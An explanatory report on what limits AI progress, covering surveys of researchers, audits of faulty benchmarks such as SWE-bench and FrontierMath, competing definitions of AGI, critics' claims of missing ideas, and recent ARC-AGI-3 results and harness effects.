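Company accounts don't record which projects researchers gave up for lack of chips, data or colleagues, but the researchers know, so several studies have asked them. The answers vary with where the respondents work and whether the question is about their own projects or the whole field.

### The CSET survey of 2022

The most direct survey dates from mid-2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a report on it in 2023, and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues presented it in a conference paper, *Resource Democratization* (2024). They listed 27,172 authors from American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people in technical AI jobs whom they found through LinkedIn. The survey received 410 complete responses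 and 123 partial ones. Of the people who completed it, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

Among respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or programmers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

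Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of a shortage, because an input can be both important and plentiful. The budget question is better evidence because respondents said what they would add. However, 82% of the academics used computers on their own premises, and a professor whose computers are already paid for would naturally spend a bigger grant on people. When respondents were asked what the government should provide, the order reversed, with 268 choosing compute and 148 choosing technical staff, although grants were more popular than either.

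Heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough of it in future, and they more often made it their first spending priority. The academics in this group worried most.

These heavy users are probably the best guide to frontier laboratories, but even they worked on a much smaller scale. The survey's top category for computing use was "more than 500,000" GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Epoch AI's high estimate for the final training run of GPT-4.5 is about 400 million GPU-hours.

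Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven progress across the field in the past decade and what would drive it in the next. The table shows how many respondents strongly agreed with each answer.

| Source of progress | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
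| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Respondents who valued talent most in their own projects gave compute the most credit for the field's past progress and put the number of researchers near the bottom. These views are compatible because a project can depend on a few skilled people even if the field gains little from having more researchers.

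The forecast period won't end for years. So far, developers aren't acting as if compute is becoming less important. Anthropic and OpenAI are still increasing their spending on it several-fold each year.

### Newer evidence from universities

No later survey seems to have repeated CSET's questions, but academics' access to compute now looks poor. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The paper also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia.

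*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, concluded that universities and government bodies already had able people but were short of resources, which nearly contradicts CSET. The workshop was making a case for national research resources, so its conclusion carries less weight than a neutral survey's would.

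*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to have more citations. It found no strong link between compute and whether the work came from academia or industry, much as the academics and industry researchers CSET surveyed had reported similar GPU-hours. Neither result is much evidence about frontier research, because companies keep many of their most expensive experiments secret.

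### Interviews with people who build models

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories. He asked how they spent their time and which parts of their work AI might take over.

The researchers surveyed considered high-level planning and the analysis of results the hardest steps to automate. Both require careful reasoning about situations nobody has met before. Planning took little dedicated time, but a poor choice of question could ruin a project. Engineering and debugging took much longer, and everyone expected AI to help with them first.

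The eight disagreed about how much it would help. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of the researchers' work. Two others expected only modest gains, and one participant called a productivity improvement of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of what the optimists described, under supervision. The shared view that planning and analysis would be harder has also held up. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments but drew unsupported conclusions from them.

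Three participants thought compute could limit automation even after the agents became good enough, since a laboratory might get more from its spare chips by running experiments than by running agents. Two also doubted that researchers could hand over all the coding, because they learn how an experiment works by dealing with its details.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent survey of staff at frontier AI companies. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at those companies and four who had left them. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

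These counts don't show that compute matters more than people today. The interviews were about a future in which AI systems do AI research and so ease the shortage of human researchers. One frontier researcher said that human time "currently is a very key constraint on progress", but expected it to stop being one when models could reliably judge their own answers. The counts also show only how many people raised a subject, not how serious they thought it was.

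One former frontier researcher guessed offhand that future AI systems might use $100,000 of compute to do research worth $1 million in salaries. If chips can supply research labour that cheaply, a laboratory will want far more of them, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas, so chips could become the constraint.

Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was in judging ideas, because models can already produce plenty of them.

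Most staff at frontier laboratories saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Interviewees suggested that laboratory staff have watched earlier objections fail, but also that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory, and that companies need to impress investors. They also said that criticism earns respect in universities, where talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

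The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found through papers about self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations. They had an AI model, Claude, sort participants' positions into the categories used in the comparison.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). The survey is the best-known evidence that researchers think ideas are missing. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

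In the published summary, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. News outlets interpreted this in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a judgement on large language models, while TechSpot described it as a judgement on adding computing power and data to current models. Fortune (2025) kept the vaguer phrase "current approaches".

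The differences matter because the summary doesn't define "scaling up" or "current approaches". Someone who expects language models to reach AGI through much more reinforcement learning could give either answer. Reinforcement learning was already in use, but a hundred times as much of it, on new kinds of tasks, might seem like a different approach. The summary also doesn't define AGI or give a date. A respondent could be sure that current approaches would fall short of AGI and still expect them to improve quickly for another ten years, so the 76% is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

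It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the questions on AGI attracted a share in that range, about 150 to 260 of the 475 respondents answered them.

About 62% of respondents estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. But 79% of those who answered the questions on reasoning said it was relevant to their own research, which means many of them were judging the importance of a subject they worked on.

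### Why a personal obstacle may not limit the field

People tend to notice the input they supply themselves. A researcher sees how a good idea rescued a project but may overlook the years of chip purchases that made the project possible. Someone who manages computing clusters may see the importance of the chips but overlook the idea.

People also adapt to shortages and then stop noticing them. One of CSET's respondents wanted more compute but chose projects that didn't depend on it, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of these. Such a person might truthfully report never having rejected a project for lack of compute, because the shortage had already limited which projects they considered. This could explain part of the difference between light and heavy users of compute. A survey can also miss a severe shortage among people who have given up on research that needs a lot of compute.

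Many researchers also don't respond to surveys. CSET had about 31,000 names on its lists and received 533 complete or partial responses. People with strong feelings about compute or hiring may have been more willing to reply. Some refuse because they dislike the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who served on the 2025 panel, declined a large survey on the future of AI because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who fear human extinction.

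A survey could mislead even if its sample were perfect and everyone answered honestly. Suppose a field has 100 teams of ten researchers, and the teams share 100,000 chips in proportion to team size. Every team has more good ideas than it can test, so its results depend only on how many experiments its 1,000 chips can run. If one team hires an eleventh member, its share rises to about 1,099 chips, and it produces almost 10% more. Every team leader can therefore truthfully say that another colleague would help their team.

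If all 100 teams hire someone, however, each still has 1,000 chips, and the field produces exactly as much as before. Doubling the number of chips would double its output. Asking the leaders how they would spend a larger budget would not reveal that chips limit the field's output either. One team can get 99 extra chips more cheaply by hiring a colleague than by buying them, which would cost about $3 million at $30,000 a chip.

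Questions about the whole field avoid this problem, but respondents have to guess at the answers. In a 2019 survey cited by Gelles and colleagues, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up AI progress by at least 50%. The survey did not ask the same question about talent or data, so it can't show which of the three would help most.

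## Audits of unclear terms and faulty benchmarks

Surveys about AGI are hard to interpret partly because respondents may define the term differently. Critics say unclear terms are a problem throughout AI research. They argue that vague concepts misdirect researchers' effort and that badly chosen tests hide failure. If they are right, clearer thinking would speed up the field even without more people, data or chips. The criticism is fifty years old, so there has been time to see how the confusion has affected research.

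### Misleading names and unexplained methods

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". As Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains, programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that those parts did what the names implied. McDermott suggested renaming such a part G0034 and checking whether anyone still believed it understood something.

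In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) found the same habit in newer work, along with speculation presented as explanation and mathematics meant mainly to impress. "Reading comprehension" had once referred to a grand challenge, but researchers had begun to use the term for accurate predictions on particular datasets. In one such dataset of news articles, a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence of the article.

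They also criticised researchers for changing several things at once without checking which change helped. In one case, researchers credited a series of improvements in language models to complicated new designs. Later tests showed that the gains came from better tuning. In those tests, a design hardly changed since 1997 did best, so anyone who had built on the new designs had been working on the wrong thing.

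Readers of their drafts replied that careless research may still be faster. A breakthrough paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each one, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for the missing tests might have done the field more harm than good.

A similar dispute had begun in December 2017, when Google's Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) and said that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. He objected that researchers relied on methods they did not understand. Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, answered that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.

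LeCun's examples show that engineers can make progress without a theory, but a theory might still have helped them. Rudolf Diesel, for instance, started from thermodynamics when he designed his engine. LeCun's stronger example is neural networks, which often worked well. Researchers still neglected them for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution. In that case, insisting on theory slowed progress more than doing without it would have.

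### What a test score measures

Researchers can check a benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is said to measure, by comparing it with other tests. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more with each other than with scores on tests of a different skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls these two properties, convergent and discriminant validity, the core of the original concept.

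*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and scored the answers. About 78% of the papers gave a definition, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, can mean many things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

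Only 16% reported statistical tests or the uncertainty in their scores. Without these, readers can mistake luck for progress. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, chance could easily explain the difference.

Some benchmarks also borrow questions from exams designed for people. In an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers usually make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on such questions doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

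The review counted missing safeguards, not wrong conclusions, and a badly documented test can still rank models correctly. Most benchmarks had only one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The sample excluded tests that laboratories released without peer review, some of which are among the most influential. Audits of individual tests provide more direct evidence of the errors' effects.

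### Errors in leading benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real software projects. A model solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests. Ninety-three software developers checked the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which estimated that only 5% to 10% contained errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much higher figure for the hardest tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a hidden test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the repair had to include a function called "get_annotation", so correct repairs that used another name failed.

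Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI tested three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce parts of the original problems or repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a required setting apparently learned from the software's release notes. The final score is hard to interpret because faulty tests lower it and memorized answers raise it.

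About 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could not solve any of those honestly, it could score at most about 84% without cheating. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The benchmark had few fair tasks left for models to solve, so the small gain could be mistaken for a slowdown in AI.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews, one by AI agents with a human researcher and one by software engineers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists corrections to a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts.

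| Benchmark | Tasks | Faulty tasks found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | about 82, from an audit of 138 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At most 73% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed more than a quarter of the faulty ones. Some faulty tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so part of the rise may come from such repairs.

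Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores overall but left their order broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects the institute's posts. The old version was therefore almost as useful for choosing the best model, but it understated how much mathematics AI could do.

Better models also helped find these faults. In May 2026, a month before the corrections, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. OpenAI says such flaws are now easier to detect because AI can inspect tasks in detail at a scale that was previously too expensive.

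### Progress while the benchmarks failed

Evidence from outside these benchmarks suggests that capabilities kept rising. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI's research organisation did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday in November 2026, up from 3.1 in mid-August.

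Both figures measure use, which can grow for reasons other than AI progress. Mathematicians may have become more willing to mention AI, and OpenAI may have had more chips for its agents. But faulty benchmark questions can't explain either increase. Together, the two increases and the corrected FrontierMath scores make it unlikely that progress was just an illusion created by bad tests.

It is harder to know whether better tests would have made progress faster. Laboratories choose what to build using private tests as well as public benchmarks, and they can see whether their own staff find a new model useful. OpenAI says faulty evaluations can affect its research priorities, but gives no example of a project that went wrong as a result.

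The same faults would do more direct harm in training, because many RL environments grade models with the same kind of tests. If 30% of 1,000 training tasks were faulty, a laboratory would spend about $700,000 on the faulty ones, at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of compute per task. That is small beside research budgets in the billions, although the damage to the model could cost more. Nobody has published error rates for the tasks that laboratories use.

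The best-documented mistake that slowed model-building was OpenAI's 2020 advice to favour larger models over more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it brought a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency for a typical notable model of 2023. In that case, OpenAI had mismeasured clearly defined quantities. No similar estimate exists for the effect of a vague term, so the case that conceptual confusion has held back model-building is weak, though its damage to measurement is much better established.

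### How definitions move forecasts

Unclear concepts also make it hard to predict when AI will reach a milestone. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same. The first, high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The second, full automation of labour, is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

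An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task (high-level machine intelligence), they should also be able to do every occupation (full automation). Yet the combined forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116.

The difference has appeared in every survey, beginning with the one described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The newest answers are from December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in Hungarian, summarises them.

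| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2022 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 18 years earlier. In the 2024 survey, the choice of question still changed the forecast by 56 years. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents in 2023 had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think harder about difficult cases.

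How the answers to one question change over time is therefore more informative than any single date. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so researchers seem to expect faster progress than they did then. But the 2024 sample of 1,580 probably included too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents.

Even specialists still confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap of 69 years as a warning about question wording, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to work in most professions as well as a typical person. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker.

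Current forecasts from different groups are even harder to compare. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the combined forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In an April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected it in 2047.

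The definitions differ greatly. The institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The later Metaculus milestone doesn't require this, but the system must be able to assemble a model car from instructions. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date for a 50% chance would be later than 2050.

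The two organisations also use different forecasters. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, while the institute recruits its panel. Changing the definition moved the Metaculus date by about four years, and changing the group of respondents moved the date in the institute's survey by three. Neither comparison explains the gap of 15 to 18 years between the two organisations' dates for general AI, and nobody has asked both organisations' forecasters the same question.

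Even a well-defined question can produce a misleading headline. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which its report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could expect 23% of the panel to choose that description and still consider rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

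### An attempt to define general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious recent attempt to settle the definition of AGI. Its 33 authors include the language model critic Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and working memory, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

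GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This breakdown gives researchers a specific weakness to work on, so it is more useful than an argument about whether GPT-5 is "close to AGI".

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that could not store new long-term memories could still score 90%, but it would have trouble learning a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also challenges the simple average, which lets a strength in one area make up for a complete failure in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

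Another problem is that the ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers had largely ignored. That definition reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Models need not follow this pattern. For example, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing memories.

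Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A company deciding whether AI can replace its accountants would need a different test, so no single definition is enough for every forecast.

Researchers who are given the same definition can still disagree. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI for them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian summary, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample was small, but a disagreement about whether AGI already exists is partly about how to judge today's systems, which a one-sentence definition doesn't specify.

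## Arguments that a fundamental idea is missing, and how their predictions fared

Clearer definitions and better tests won't help much if current methods can't produce general intelligence. Several well-known researchers think current methods can't, and 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling them up would be enough. If they are right, extra chips, data and staff will bring smaller and smaller gains until someone has a new idea. The critics disagree about what is missing, and some of their claims can now be checked against later models.

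### What the critics think is missing

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can make a program good at almost any task by giving it enough rules or examples, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls generalisation to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence". On this view, models lack the ability to learn a new skill from little experience.

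Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which would predict how a situation will change and how the system's own actions would affect it. A system with a world model could plan by comparing the likely results of several actions. He expects world models to come from training on video, because text leaves out much of what everyone knows about the physical world. In a 2022 podcast interview, he gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

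Gary Marcus's main complaint about deep learning is that it is unreliable. In 2022 he wrote that it was "hitting a wall", because neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data but make strange mistakes elsewhere. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, whose rules apply to every case, however unusual.

Ilya Sutskever gave his version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He thought the second would probably have the better career, but that models are more like the first. They get excellent test scores, yet a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

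Sutskever argues that a better way of learning must exist because people seem to have one. Evolution may explain why children learn to see and walk so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years, but it does not explain learning mathematics or programming well, because those skills are too recent. He allows that neurons may simply do more computation than scientists believe. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and guesses that a system that learns like a person is 5 to 20 years away.

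Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a more specific problem in another of Patel's interviews, *AGI is still a decade away*, in October 2025. Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A model retains what it learned in training only vaguely, as a person remembers a book read a year ago. It can use the text of its current conversation in detail, but loses it when the next conversation begins. Patel calculated that one version of Llama 3 has 0.07 bits of parameters for each training token and uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in a conversation, about 35 million times as much. People seem to turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and models have no equivalent.

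| Critic | Missing ability | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently | A model masters unfamiliar tasks with no more experience than people need |
| LeCun | Predicting the results of actions | A model trained mainly on text works out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and plans accordingly |
| Marcus | Reliability in unusual cases | A neural network without built-in rules makes no more mistakes than a careful expert |
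| Sutskever | Generalising as well as people do | Training in one field makes models much better in others, with far less data |
| Karpathy | Continual learning | An AI worker gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee does |

### The bitter lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument on the other side, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claims that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, until a simpler method overtakes it by using more computing power. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should work on search and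 learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Many researchers at frontier laboratories hold a similar view about language models. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected gradual improvements to lead to automated research. The turn to reinforcement learning after late 2024 gave them another example of a general method producing abilities that pretraining had not.

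The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that general methods also depend on human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the training method and assemble the data, so their knowledge still enters the system, but at a different point.

The general methods were also ideas, and someone had to think of search, neural networks and the Transformer before anyone could scale them up. Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and halved its error rate using improvements to algorithms from the next 33 years. To reduce it further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training.

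Sutton's history is therefore good evidence against building in expert knowledge, but it doesn't show that the field already has all the general methods it needs. Sutton himself is not satisfied with language models. According to Patel, Sutton thinks a general AI should work out what is going on from raw sensory data, as an animal does.

Sutskever thinks the next important idea may not need many chips to test. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. If important ideas can still be tested on so few chips, progress is limited by a lack of good ideas, and Sutskever says there are now more companies than ideas. Patel objected that the Transformer won people over only as it kept working at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with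 compute, which supports Patel's objection, because a laboratory with few chips could easily miss such an idea or pick the wrong one.

### Three generations of ARC tests

Chollet released the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers is little help. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the highest score in the 2022 and 2023 competitions was 30%.

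Chollet and colleagues still called the test "unbeaten" in early December 2024, when the record on its private puzzles was 55.5%. Later that month, OpenAI announced a score of 87.5% for a preview of its o3 model that used a lot of computing power. Critics then asked whether o3 had shown intelligence or whether the test had never measured intelligence.

The second version had harder puzzles of the same kind. In May 2025 the best score was 3.0%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as noise. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

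The third version replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that success would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning and memory. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took low scores on an early version as a sign that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence.

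*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games when they came out in March 2026, while every frontier model scored below 1%. The best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that scores had begun to rise fast, and that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

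| Model | When | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% in a different set-up.

### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

Neither figure is the share of games solved. The score for each level depends on how many moves the model needs compared with a person:

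level score = (human moves / model moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. The score counts only moves, not the time spent thinking between them. According to The Decoder, the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, but it may well be better than an ordinary player would score.

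The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that describes the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings enabled. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

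Memory helped Astra even more than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with the setting at maximum.

A harness can also solve the problem for the model. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair result. It is also the better score to compare with people's, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

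The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models, because they all use the same standard harness. Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, in about two months.

### General ability or practice?

The sudden improvement doesn't prove that models had become better at unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar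 way.

That is how Sutskever's first student would perform. Practice could also explain part of Astra's score. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, so this can't be ruled out. The explanation also fits the history of the tests, because scores fell to almost zero with each new version. That would be surprising if models had gained a general ability to learn from working on the previous version.

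But models have recovered much faster with each new version. The first version lasted five years, the second about 16 months, and the third less than six months if the 99.9% result counts. Either models have become more general, or laboratories have become very quick at training them for a new type of task. Either explanation would weaken the claim that a missing idea is holding back progress now, although under the second, models would still depend on someone preparing the right training for them.

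### Predictions that failed

LeCun's example of the table failed quickly. By 2023 ordinary chatbots could say that the object would move with it. In the same year, he argued that long answers from language models were bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of containing a fatal error, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects itself. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, so they can solve problems that take many thousands of tokens.

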